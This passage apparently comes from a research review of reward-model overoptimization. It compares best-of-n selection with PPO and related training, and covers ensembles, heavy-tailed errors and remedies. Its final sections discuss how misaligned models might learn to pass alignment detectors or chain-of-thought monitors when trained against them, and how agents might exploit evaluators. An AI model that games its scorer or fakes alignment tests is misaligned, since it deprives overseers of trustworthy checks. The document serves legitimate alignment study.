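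With best-of-n, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization. The plain average did overoptimize when the labels were noisy, as the example would suggest. The ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO than with best-of-n. The cautious rules reduced it, but Coste and colleagues had to add a small KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. This penalty did not notably reduce performance. With a single proxy, they needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably limited the gold score.

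Best-of-n was tested over a much smaller range than PPO, so the results don't show that PPO exploits an ensemble in a way that best-of-n doesn't. The best-of-n runs stopped at 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, which already took about 700 GPU hours, while some PPO runs passed 150 nats. An ensemble that only moved the peak from 6 nats to 12 would seem to have eliminated overoptimization for best-of-n, because the runs stopped before the new peak.

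Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using real preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed within each size, and fine-tuned each into five reward models. They could then compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not.

All 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet when two models with different pretraining scored the same sixteen answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time. They agreed even less after the researchers trained a policy against one of them. The preference data did not determine how to score unusual answers, so the reward models scored them differently.

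Reward model ensembles helped both reinforcement learning and best-of-n more when their members were pretrained separately. On Reddit posts, the summary chosen by best-of-n beat one from the original policy 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. These win rates are based on scores from an even larger reward model.

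PPO again reached far higher KL than best-of-n, and at those higher values the judge's score sometimes fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most with single reward models and least with the more diverse ensembles. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors. Evaluation with a separate language model, not trained on those data, showed more reward hacking in the PPO results.

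Some errors survived because every member of the ensemble made them. After PPO training, about half of the policy's answers to general requests were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was rewarded for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was rewarded for factual consistency. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data, in which case their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

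Best-of-n could produce some of these habits without any training. Suppose the original policy writes a list 8% of the time and the reward model always prefers lists. With nine samples, the chance of getting at least one list is 1 − 0.92⁹, or 53%, so best-of-9 would produce lists as often as PPO did. Summaries twice the usual length may be much rarer, and best-of-n could return one only if it were among the samples.

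Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a way to build a robust reward model with less compute, lists earlier attempts to save it: ensembles that share most of one network, ensembles that train only small added matrices, and a single model whose weights are the average of several models' weights. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the compute-saving methods they knew of all started from one pretrained model, so these methods lack the kind of diversity that helped most in their tests.

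### Predicting PPO results from best-of-n

If PPO and best-of-n exploit similar errors, a reward model that misleads one should also mislead the other. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, using 14 publicly available reward models and mathematics problems. Because the problems were mathematical, they could use the correctness of the final answer as the gold score instead of another reward model.

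They ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples per problem and fitted the 2022 best-of-n formula to both scores. Their measure of overoptimization is

γ = (area between the proxy and gold curves) / (area under the gold curve),

with d on the horizontal axis. If the gold score is d(0.5 − 0.1d), as in the earlier example, and the proxy score is 0.5d, then γ is 0.5 for the stretch up to the gold peak. A perfect proxy would have a γ of 0.

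Across the 14 reward models, γ, which is measured from selection alone, accounted for more than 70% of the variation in how well PPO training worked. This fits the 2022 finding that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look alike at equal proxy score. It is less direct evidence than that finding, because a reward model that is better at mathematics would have a lower γ and also produce better PPO results, even if the two methods exploited different errors.

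Measuring γ takes over 500,000 generated answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that could predict it with less computation. The benchmark designs that matched γ most closely were not the best at predicting PPO results. One had an r² of about 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 with PPO. Best-of-n results evidently don't reflect everything that determines PPO's success.

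### How much the preference data allow

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Above that threshold, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though they found no neat formula relating α and β to the amount of data. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one pass, but one pass over 8,000 helped substantially.

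Aouad and colleagues supply a formula for the highest gold score that a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain should grow as

√min(log M, K).

The K part comes from the √(2K) bound in the worked model. The log M part comes from the number of answers compared, which is at most 2M for M comparisons. If each answer's gold score is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so an optimizer can do no better than find the best of those 2M. The largest of 2M such draws is on average at most σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean, where σ is the distribution's standard deviation.

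Only some of the compared answers will suit a new question. If a fraction p of them do, the bound becomes

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit equals the KL limit at 13.3 nats if p = 1 and at 6.4 nats if p = 0.001. Beyond that point, more KL can't raise the bound, and it means the optimizer can exploit the proxy's errors further.

The gold standard was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The largest training set contained 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 by changing the number of prompts, and tested every proxy on 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each M, they recorded the highest gold score best-of-n reached at any n.

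For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The data clearly show slow growth but don't settle its exact form. For the two larger proxies, however, statistical tests favoured √(log M). With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

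The researchers then replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, and the fits barely changed. Without training a policy, they gave each of the 8,192 sampled answers a weight proportional to e^(score/β), normalized the weights, and used them to average the gold scores. This method could give weight only to answers that best-of-n could also select, and its KL could never exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats. PPO runs reach KLs many times larger and can produce answers outside the sample. The agreement supports the worked model's result that the two distributions are similar, but it doesn't show that the law holds for PPO.

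The experiment also tests only the log M part, because it picks the best n for each proxy instead of fixing a KL budget. The close fit is also weak evidence for the proof's mechanism. In the proof, a comparison is useful only when one of its answers also suits the new question, whereas real reward models learn general features of good answers. With 600 comparisons, the proxy was trained on only two prompts and then tested on 128 new ones.

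A KL budget set using the law may be too small for PPO. As the drift example shows, PPO can increase KL divergence through changes that affect neither score. A PPO policy at 13 nats may have used only a few of them to raise the proxy score, so stopping there could forgo much of the improvement that the preference data allow.

### Training a model to reproduce best-of-n

PPO changes the model's weights and best-of-n doesn't, and the two methods also aim at different distributions of answers. Researchers can separate the effects of these differences by training a model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution. If the training succeeded perfectly, the model would have the same proxy and gold scores as best-of-n, even though its weights had been changed by gradient updates.

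*BOND* trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution with two kinds of update. The imitation update draws n answers from the original model and makes the highest-scoring one more likely. The policy gradient update samples an answer from the model in training and rewards it with log F(s), where s is the answer's score and F(s) is the share of the original model's answers that score no higher. With a KL penalty weighted by 1/(n − 1), the optimum of the policy gradient objective is the best-of-n distribution.

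On a summarization task with n = 8, imitation alone raised the rank of the model's answers much less than the policy gradient did. An equal mixture of the two raised it about as much as the policy gradient alone and came closer to the best-of-n distribution overall. All three methods used the same target, scorer and starting model, so the update rule alone considerably changed the result.

Other researchers have used different updates for the same target. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell developed variational best-of-n at about the same time, and according to *BOND*, it uses only the second kind of update. BoNBoN trains on the best and worst answers together.

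The log F(s) reward limits how much an extremely high score can add. The median answer gets log 0.5, or −0.69, and one at the 99th percentile gets −0.01. Even the highest possible score can add only another 0.01. Training therefore rewards avoiding bad answers much more than finding exceptional ones, and *BOND* conjectures that this makes reward hacking less likely. Its experiments measure the proxy score and KL but not a separate gold score, so they don't test the conjecture.

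For larger models, a variant called J-BOND uses only two comparison answers per prompt, sampled from a slowly updated copy of the model in training. The model's own answer gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both and 0 otherwise. An average answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −(log 16)/4, which is again log 0.5.

On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a higher proxy score at a given KL than REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, did with any of the four KL penalties the researchers tried. J-BOND's advantage can't come from its target, because REINFORCE's target, the exponentially tilted distribution, has the highest average score possible at its KL. The REINFORCE runs must have fallen short of that target. Another test with J-BOND supports the warning about KL. Updating the comparison model a little at every step, instead of all at once every 50 steps,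 gave the same proxy score at a much lower KL.

Selection can also imitate the tilted distribution that reinforcement learning targets. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution and then picks the best candidate. At equal average score, its KL divergence from the base model is almost the same as the tilted distribution's. Researchers can therefore compare a trained policy with a nearly exact version of its target that requires no training, as long as the target is close enough to the base model for sampling to reach.

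*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which best-of-n often beat KL-penalized reinforcement learning on win rate at a given KL. The J-BOND results suggest that these wins may come more from imperfect training than from an advantage of the best-of-n distribution. They concern the proxy score, so they don't show which method was hurt more by the proxy's errors.

A policy gradient can also prepare a model for best-of-n instead of replacing it. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model using GRPO, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. On one set of programming problems, the chance of solving a problem in a single attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeded fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The unit tests aren't a learned scorer, so errors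 in a reward model can't explain the fall. The trained model's answers had become less varied, and some correct solutions that the original model occasionally found had become too rare to appear.

Their remedy keeps the policy gradient but rewards the best of k answers instead of each answer alone. It samples n answers, forms every possible group of k, and credits each group's highest reward to all its members. For example, three answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 form three groups of two, whose highest rewards are 0.5, 1 and 1. Dividing each answer's total by the number of groups gives credits of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.67. The middle answer receives no more credit than the worst one, so training doesn't favor safe, mediocre answers over risky ones that might score higher. Bagirov and colleagues report improvements of up to 3.7 percentage points in the best-of-k reward over other training methods.

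## Best-of-n selection with very many samples

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to the gold score of best-of-n turns downward once n is large enough, although engineers often treat the method as the safe way to use a flawed scorer because it returns only answers that the reference model wrote. Every extra draw is another chance to sample an answer that the scorer badly overrates, and a single such answer can be selected over better ones.

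### A rare flaw that always wins

Suppose a scorer is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000, and the quality of those answers follows a standard normal distribution. The remaining one in 1,000 contains a flaw that the scorer rewards, such as an invented citation, and it outscores every sound answer although its quality is −2. Best-of-n returns a flawed answer whenever at least one of the n samples is flawed, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

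| Samples | Chance that a flawed answer wins | Average quality | Win rate against a fresh answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.50 | 90% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.08 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.07 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | −2.00 | 2% |

The average quality of the selected sample peaks when n is about 80. With 10,000 samples, the selected one is almost certainly among the few with a large scoring error. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal this problem, because this scorer ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly.

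### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Real errors vary in size, so the effect of a large n depends on how quickly large errors become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the score as quality plus error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, and light-tailed otherwise. For example, normal errors are light-tailed, while an error that exceeds x with probability x⁻³, for x above 1, is heavy-tailed.

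Two theorems by Kwa and colleagues come close to describing best-of-n. Both concern the average quality of answers whose score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises, and assume that quality and error are independent. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, this average grows without bound. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average falls back to its value before selection. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

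For example, an answer can score 20 with a quality of 3 and an error of 17, or with average quality and an error of 20. A quality of 3 is about 90 times rarer than average quality. With the x⁻³ tail, an error of 17 is only 1.9 times as likely as one of 20, so most answers that score 20 are of about average quality. With a standard normal error, 17 is about 10²⁴ times as likely as 20, so a high score is strong evidence of high quality.

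Keeping the top one in 8,000 answers raises average quality by about 2.8 if the error is standard normal, but only by 0.15 if it has the x⁻³ tail. For the top one in a million, the gains are 3.5 and 0.03.

A KL penalty also fails when scores have heavy tails. If the score itself exceeds x with probability x⁻³, scores above 10,000 occur once in 10¹² answers. A model that produces them once in 1,000 answers has an average score 15 points higher, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the original model. At that KL, the average of a normally distributed score with the same standard deviation could rise by at most 0.17. The other 999 answers in 1,000 are the same as before, so quality need not improve.

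Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure in KL-penalized training. Compressing the scores into a bounded range would not help best-of-n, because it uses only their order.

### Searching the tail with token gradients

Sampling reveals little about the far tail, since 30,000 draws will usually miss a one-in-a-million score. Kwa and colleagues therefore combined sampling with a search method from jailbreak research. The search follows the reward model's gradient through discrete text, using it to suggest which tokens to replace and then scoring the resulting text to see which replacements help.

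They examined open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of sampled text mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The gradient search on the larger model found only modest scores, in text that a language model would almost never write. A model that produced the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model, Llama 2-chat. It would gain far less score than selection could at the same KL divergence. The results are consistent with light tails.

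That is less reassuring than it may seem, because the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Quality is also only guaranteed to keep rising if the scorer's errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate this assumption, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall.

In one example, quality is standard normal, and the scorer's error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average quality and is zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Even so, extremely high scores come almost entirely from answers in that middle range, so raising the score threshold cannot push average quality above 1.

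### Coverage and the cost of more draws

A large n is useful when the reference model rarely produces good answers. Theorists measure this with a coverage coefficient,

C = E[q(y)/p₀(y)], with y drawn from q,

where p₀ is the reference model and q is a better distribution that one would like to match. If p₀ answers correctly 5% of the time and q consists of just those correct answers in the same proportions, C is 20. A larger coefficient means poorer coverage.

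Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this coefficient to bound how far best-of-n falls short of q. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on answers from p₀, and let scores run from 0 to 1. Apart from a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

C · log(1/ε)/n + √(n · ε²),

provided n is large enough relative to C. The first term falls as more draws make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The second comes from the fact that best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. The mean squared error on its chosen answers can therefore be up to n · ε², and the average error up to the square root of that.

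They also construct cases in which the loss does grow with √n, so the downturn is not just due to a loose bound. Even at the best n, the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method's is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and coverage, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001.

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, which controls both the number of candidates and the strength of the selection. Huang and colleagues separate the two by sampling from

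p₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where β sets the caution and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Their algorithm first uses a batch of draws to estimate λ. It then goes through the draws and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. The weight rises in a straight line with the score, so no answer becomes more than about 1/β times as likely. With β = 0.05, the flawed answers in the example would make up at most about 2% of the output, however many candidates the algorithm drew.

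Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. Each arrow goes from the result for plain best-of-8,192 to the result for the regularized method.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
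|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 → 0.9 | −5.6 → −0.7 | 3.3 → 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 → 5.6 | 7.6 → 14.3 | 15.4 → 18.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 → 12.0 | 25.4 → 24.5 | 41.7 → 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 → 12.4 | 16.2 → 21.1 | 21.7 → 26.7 |

The regularized method did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant, and it used the best β for each comparison. Plain best-of-n with 8,192 samples hurt results only with the weakest scorer. Huang and colleagues suspect that best-of-n benefited from grading answers only as right or wrong. With such grading, q multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal when n is chosen well.

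### Average quality or win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge best-of-n more favorably than the earlier paper did, which Block also worked on. They change three of the measures used in that paper.

| What the theory measures | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Average gold score | Win rate against a fresh answer from p₀ |
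| The scorer's error | Mean squared difference from the gold score | Share of random pairs that it ranks differently from the gold score |
| Distance from p₀ to q | Chi-squared divergence, which is C − 1 up to a constant factor | The part of q's probability that exceeds M times p₀'s |

Sriraman and Block argue that their measures suit language models better than squared error does, because developers usually train and test reward models on comparisons. Also, doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-n picks. With their measures, the loss from the scorer's errors is at most about n times the share of misranked pairs, ignoring a logarithm. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among all methods that only sample from p₀ and score the samples.

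The conclusion changes for win rate because the hard cases for average quality involve rare answers whose gold score is very different from their proxy score. Such an answer can change the average a lot, but it counts as at most one loss in the win rate. In the example with flawed answers, the win rate peaks at 94% with about 31 samples. If the flawed answers had a quality of −100 instead of −2, the best n for win rate would barely change, but the best n for average quality would drop from about 80 to 6.

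Win rate is therefore a reasonable measure for a chatbot whose worst answers are merely unhelpful, but a poor one where a rare answer could do serious harm. According to both papers, plain best-of-n gets worse when n is too large.

Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw n answers and return a random one from the top n/M. With M = 100 and n = 10,000, the method picks from the top 100 answers. About ten of those are flawed in the example, so it returns a flawed answer about 10% of the time instead of almost always, and average quality is about 2.2. Drawing more answers would not raise that rate. An engineer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a falling score at large n is not a concern.

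### Soft selection and a penalty for atypical answers

Soft best-of-n also chooses at random, but it can return any of the n candidates. It returns candidate i with probability proportional to e^(τ·r(yᵢ)). With τ = 0 the choice is uniform, and as τ grows it becomes ordinary best-of-n. If τ stays fixed while n grows, the output distribution approaches exponential tilting.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* first rescales the scores so that they are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the reference model. The KL from the reference model is then at most

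log(n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−τ))),

which never exceeds τ. In the example, τ = 5 limits flawed answers to about 0.5% of the output, but the average answer reaches only the 81st percentile by score. With τ = 100, the average answer reaches the 99th percentile and flawed answers make up 9.5%. In both theory and experiments, the paper finds that smoothing reduces overoptimization, especially when the scorer is poor. An accurate scorer leaves less to gain from ignoring part of its ranking.

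These methods treat all high-scoring answers alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead try to identify the ones whose scores are less reliable. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error means the answer is probably atypical, so the method subtracts a multiple of the error from the answer's score.

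They tested this with answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model. They trained the small network only on GSM8K questions. The third benchmark, BigBench-Hard, is a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each arrow in the table shows the change from the highest accuracy at any n to the accuracy at n = 512.

| What ranks the answers | GSM8K, % correct | MATH-500, % correct | BigBench-Hard, % correct |
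|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. But on the two benchmarks outside the training data, the best results came from ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most typical answer. Part of the gain may therefore come from typical answers being correct more often, which may not be true for tasks where the best answer is unusual. The choice of features also mattered. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, the penalty never raised peak accuracy above that of the reward model alone.

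A flaw that looks ordinary would escape this penalty. An invented citation in an otherwise typical answer may produce quite normal features.

### Finding the flaw before optimizing

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) repair the scorer before optimization and leave the optimization procedure unchanged. Their method, envelope sampling, selects outputs for experts to label. Labelling random outputs from the reference model seldom helps with rare flaws. In the example, 100 random labels would miss the flawed answers about 90% of the time.

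The envelope is a distribution over outputs, built from the models that KL-penalized training would produce with each reward close to the current scorer. An output's probability under the envelope is the highest probability that any of these models gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. An output that some plausible training run could make common therefore has a fair chance of being labeled. One way to sample from the envelope is to optimize a model against the unrepaired scorer, draw outputs from it, and keep the less likely ones more often.

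Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a case much like the example, with one good output and K overrated bad ones that share a small probability ε. Experts must provide about K log K labels if the outputs come from the envelope, and about 1/ε times as many if they come from the reference model. No other way of choosing outputs needs substantially fewer labels than the envelope.

One test used a language model that writes clinical notes and an automated judge that rewards completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, which were rare before training. The researchers labelled eight notes, had another language model use the labels to revise the judge's rubric, and trained the note-writer on the revised judge's preferences. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight labelled notes came from the original model, but fell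 to 1.0% when they came from the envelope.

In the other test, a model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimizing against this judge would have raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. When the judge was repaired using 256 labels on the original model's answers, optimizing against it still gave an error rate above 33%, compared with 2.1% when the 256 labels were on envelope samples.

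Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats training as exact exponential tilting and analyses a simplified case, and that a language model stood in for physicians in the clinical test. They also say that engineers typically cannot verify the assumption that the true reward is close to the scorer. Neither test used best-of-n, but the same idea should still apply. Each label on a best-of-1,000 winner would have a 63% chance of exposing the flaw in the example, compared with 0.1% for a label on a random answer.

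### What large n shares with gradient ascent

With enough candidates, best-of-n, like gradient ascent, keeps raising the proxy score after actual quality has stopped improving, and the score does not show when to stop. A scorer's accuracy on typical outputs does not prevent this with either method, because both end up with outputs whose scores are far from typical.

Best-of-n can select only from outputs the reference model generates, unless engineers retrain the model on the winners and select again. Kwa and colleagues used token gradients to find a string with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under Llama 2-chat. Their search took about eight hours on one GPU. Best-of-10,000 could raise the probability of producing that string to at most about 10⁻⁵⁷⁸.

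## What the difference means for training advanced AI on proxies

Developers can score whole models as well as single answers. A developer with an imperfect measure of, say, honesty can train a model to score well on it, or leave it out of training and use it only to decide which trained models to keep. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, disagree about how much this choice matters.

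### The cases closest to language-model training

Language model developers use scores constantly but rarely compute the scorer's gradient. The experiments most like current practice are therefore those that compare PPO with best-of-n, using either single reward models or ensembles. GRPO training on programming problems is also close, although its scores come from unit tests. DDPO and the reinforcement learning of Janus-Pro use the same kind of update for image generation.

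DRaFT, pixel attacks on classifiers, and robot actors trained to raise a critic's score all need the scorer's gradient, so they are less informative about chatbots trained with PPO, which doesn't use it. People preferred pictures from a model trained with a policy gradient to DRaFT's at nearly the same proxy score, but that is weak evidence about such chatbots.

This could change if developers train against detectors that read a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Activations are continuous, so a developer could differentiate the detector and pass its gradient straight into the model's weights. That would resemble DRaFT more than PPO, and a tiny change in the activations might be enough to pass the detector.

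### Keeping a test out of training

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, imagines a developer with a fairly good test for alignment and a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model. The test is easy to circumvent, because a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

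Suppose 10 of every 100 models are aligned, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 20% of misaligned ones. Then 9 aligned models and 18 misaligned ones pass. A developer who trains one model after another until one passes ends up with an aligned model a third of the time, after 3.7 attempts on average. In MacDermott's own example, the test passes only 10% of misaligned models, and the developer ends up with an aligned model half the time.

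Now suppose the developer adds to the training loss a penalty for failing the test. If misaligned models learn to pass 90% of the time, 9 aligned and 81 misaligned models pass, so 10% of the passing models are aligned, the same share as with no test. MacDermott thinks this is the likely result but doesn't claim to prove it, since the penalty might also change the course of training in other ways. The result for selection, by contrast, follows from Bayes' rule.

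He compares the two strategies to two ways of giving a million pounds to a French speaker, where the test is to translate one sentence. Someone who stops strangers and asks them to translate it will probably find a French speaker. Someone who advertises the sentence and the prize on a poster will probably pay the first passer-by who looks up the translation.

MacDermott distinguishes methods by whether the test's results change the weights. It doesn't matter whether the penalty enters through the detector's derivative or a policy gradient, so by his argument PPO belongs with DRaFT rather than with best-of-n.

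The pass mark also helps protect the developer, because waiting for a pass makes each passing model only 3.7 times (1/0.27) as likely as before, no matter how many models fail first. Training a thousand models and keeping the one with the highest score would select much harder and carry the risks of a large n. MacDermott acknowledges that engineers usually seek the highest validation score and use earlier scores to decide what to try next. He thinks overfitting to a validation set is possible but much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to a training objective.

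A developer who uses earlier test results to choose the next attempt is slowly training on the test. The selection pressure accumulates, as it does with repeated best-of-n. Suppose that of 100 training ideas, 10 produce aligned models that pass 90% of the time, 10 produce misaligned models that always pass, and 80 produce misaligned models that pass 10% of the time. Overall, 20% of misaligned models still pass. After each round, the developer keeps only the ideas whose models passed and uses them to train new models.

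| Round | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned share of the models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 60% | 43% |
| 3 | 93% | 42% |
| 10 | 100% | 26% |
| 20 | 100% | 11% |

The second round helps, but by the third, misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones, so a pass is slight evidence of misalignment. After twenty rounds the developer is almost back at 10%, despite never using the test in a loss function.

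Selection also helps little when aligned models are rare and tests are poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass a test as the others, 2% of the models that pass will be aligned. MacDermott accepts this but suggests that several independent tests could together be as good as one very good test. If their errors were fully independent, ten tests of that quality would raise the aligned share of models that pass them all to 91%. Full independence is hard to achieve, since even Eisenstein and colleagues' separately pretrained reward models had many errors in common.

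The training ideas may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt is aligned with probability one third, as before. If the first model fails and the second passes, the probability that the second is aligned is only 6%, because the first failure is evidence that no idea works. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes has a 10% chance of ending up with an aligned model, the same as without the test.

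### When training on the test could still win

A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, starts from the same rule in the form of odds:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

Training on the test can change both factors on the right. In the example with a 20% pass rate, suppose training makes the test useless but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%. The developer then does better than with selection, which reaches 33%, and discards fewer models. If each failed run costs $10 billion, the reply's illustrative figure, waiting for a pass without training on the test would waste $27 billion on average.

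The share might rise if a model's values form early and then persist. A weak model may be unable to fake a test, so rewarding a pass at that stage could favour the real property. Rewarding a pass later, when the model can easily fake the test, might only teach it to fake. The reply also describes how training on a test can do harm. If developers reward a model for confessing few mistakes, an honest model with small faults is penalized for admitting them, while a dishonest one avoids the penalty by admitting nothing.

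Even if failing and passing models lie close together, as MacDermott assumes, the effect of training also depends on the rest of the loss. If the rest of the loss is 10 units lower for the failing version, a bonus of 1 unit for passing changes little. If it is equal for both versions, that bonus could make detectable misalignment undetectable.

Lin and colleagues' robot experiments contain a small example of this trade-off. The actor trained with the critic supplied better candidates than the clone when there were few to choose from, but worse ones when there were many. A developer who can afford only one or two very large training runs also has few candidates to choose from.

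*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues that training against a proxy for desired behaviour can help produce that behaviour. The monitors in its title read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The essay describes current language models as fairly well aligned in some important ways. This doesn't conflict with MacDermott's narrower warning about losing a test that a developer would otherwise have had.

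### Agents that search for high ratings

Some researchers think the danger depends mainly on what a trained agent is trying to achieve. Suppose a company wants an AI that makes diamonds, and the company has an evaluator that predicts how many diamonds a plan will yield. If the agent's goal is to find the plan with the highest prediction, it can succeed by finding a plan whose yield the evaluator overestimates. The evaluator then has to be accurate for every plan the agent can think of.

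An agent that wants diamonds may use the same evaluator to compare a few plans. It has good reason to avoid the evaluator's errors and none to look for them, because acting on an error would leave it with fewer diamonds.

A policy gradient strengthens whatever computation led to a high score, whether that was a habit, a desire for diamonds or a desire for the score. Gradient updates alone therefore don't make an agent seek high ratings. On this view, rewards shape an agent without necessarily becoming what it wants, so developers should try to instil the goal they intend and avoid building an agent that aims at evaluations.

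Critics reply that the same problem returns during training. If the agent shows the camera a picture of diamonds and the company rewards it by mistake, the company may be training an agent that wants pictures of diamonds. A capable agent will pursue that goal just as hard, even if it has no interest in fooling an evaluator. Defenders answer that training can go wrong for either kind of agent, but only the one that seeks high ratings also has an incentive to attack its evaluator.

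The critics doubt that this makes the evaluator-based design clearly worse. An evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit it, and it could check the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan. It could also be uncertain whether diamonds or sapphires are better and give higher scores to plans that would help to find out, which allows for correction in a way that a goal fixed during training does not.

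They also disagree about whether considering only a few plans is safer. Three ordinary plans will seldom include one that fools the evaluator, while 10,000 may well include one, as with the flawed answers under best-of-n. But this assumes that the source of the plans has no tendency to fool the evaluator. If the agent learned to generate plans by training on the same evaluator's scores, even its first three may be bad.

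Some agents have no explicit desire for high ratings but still search for highly rated plans. A common design simulates many courses of action and picks the one that a critic values most. This search favours actions the critic overrates, whatever the designers intended. Some expect a reflective agent to notice this and choose safer ways of planning. Others point out that reflective people still talk themselves into cults and dangerous ideologies.

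The experiments with language models support the claim that gradient training needn't produce a model that seeks high ratings, but they also show that reward hacking doesn't require such a model. For example, a simple habit would explain why Eisenstein and colleagues' policies wrote so many lists after PPO training. The difference between having a bad habit and seeking high ratings matters more after training, because a model with a bad habit keeps that habit, while an agent that seeks high ratings can find new errors in the scorer as its abilities or circumstances change. If a service applies best-of-10,000 to every question, the whole system also searches for highly rated answers, even though the model inside it does not.

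### Fresh feedback and the number of labels

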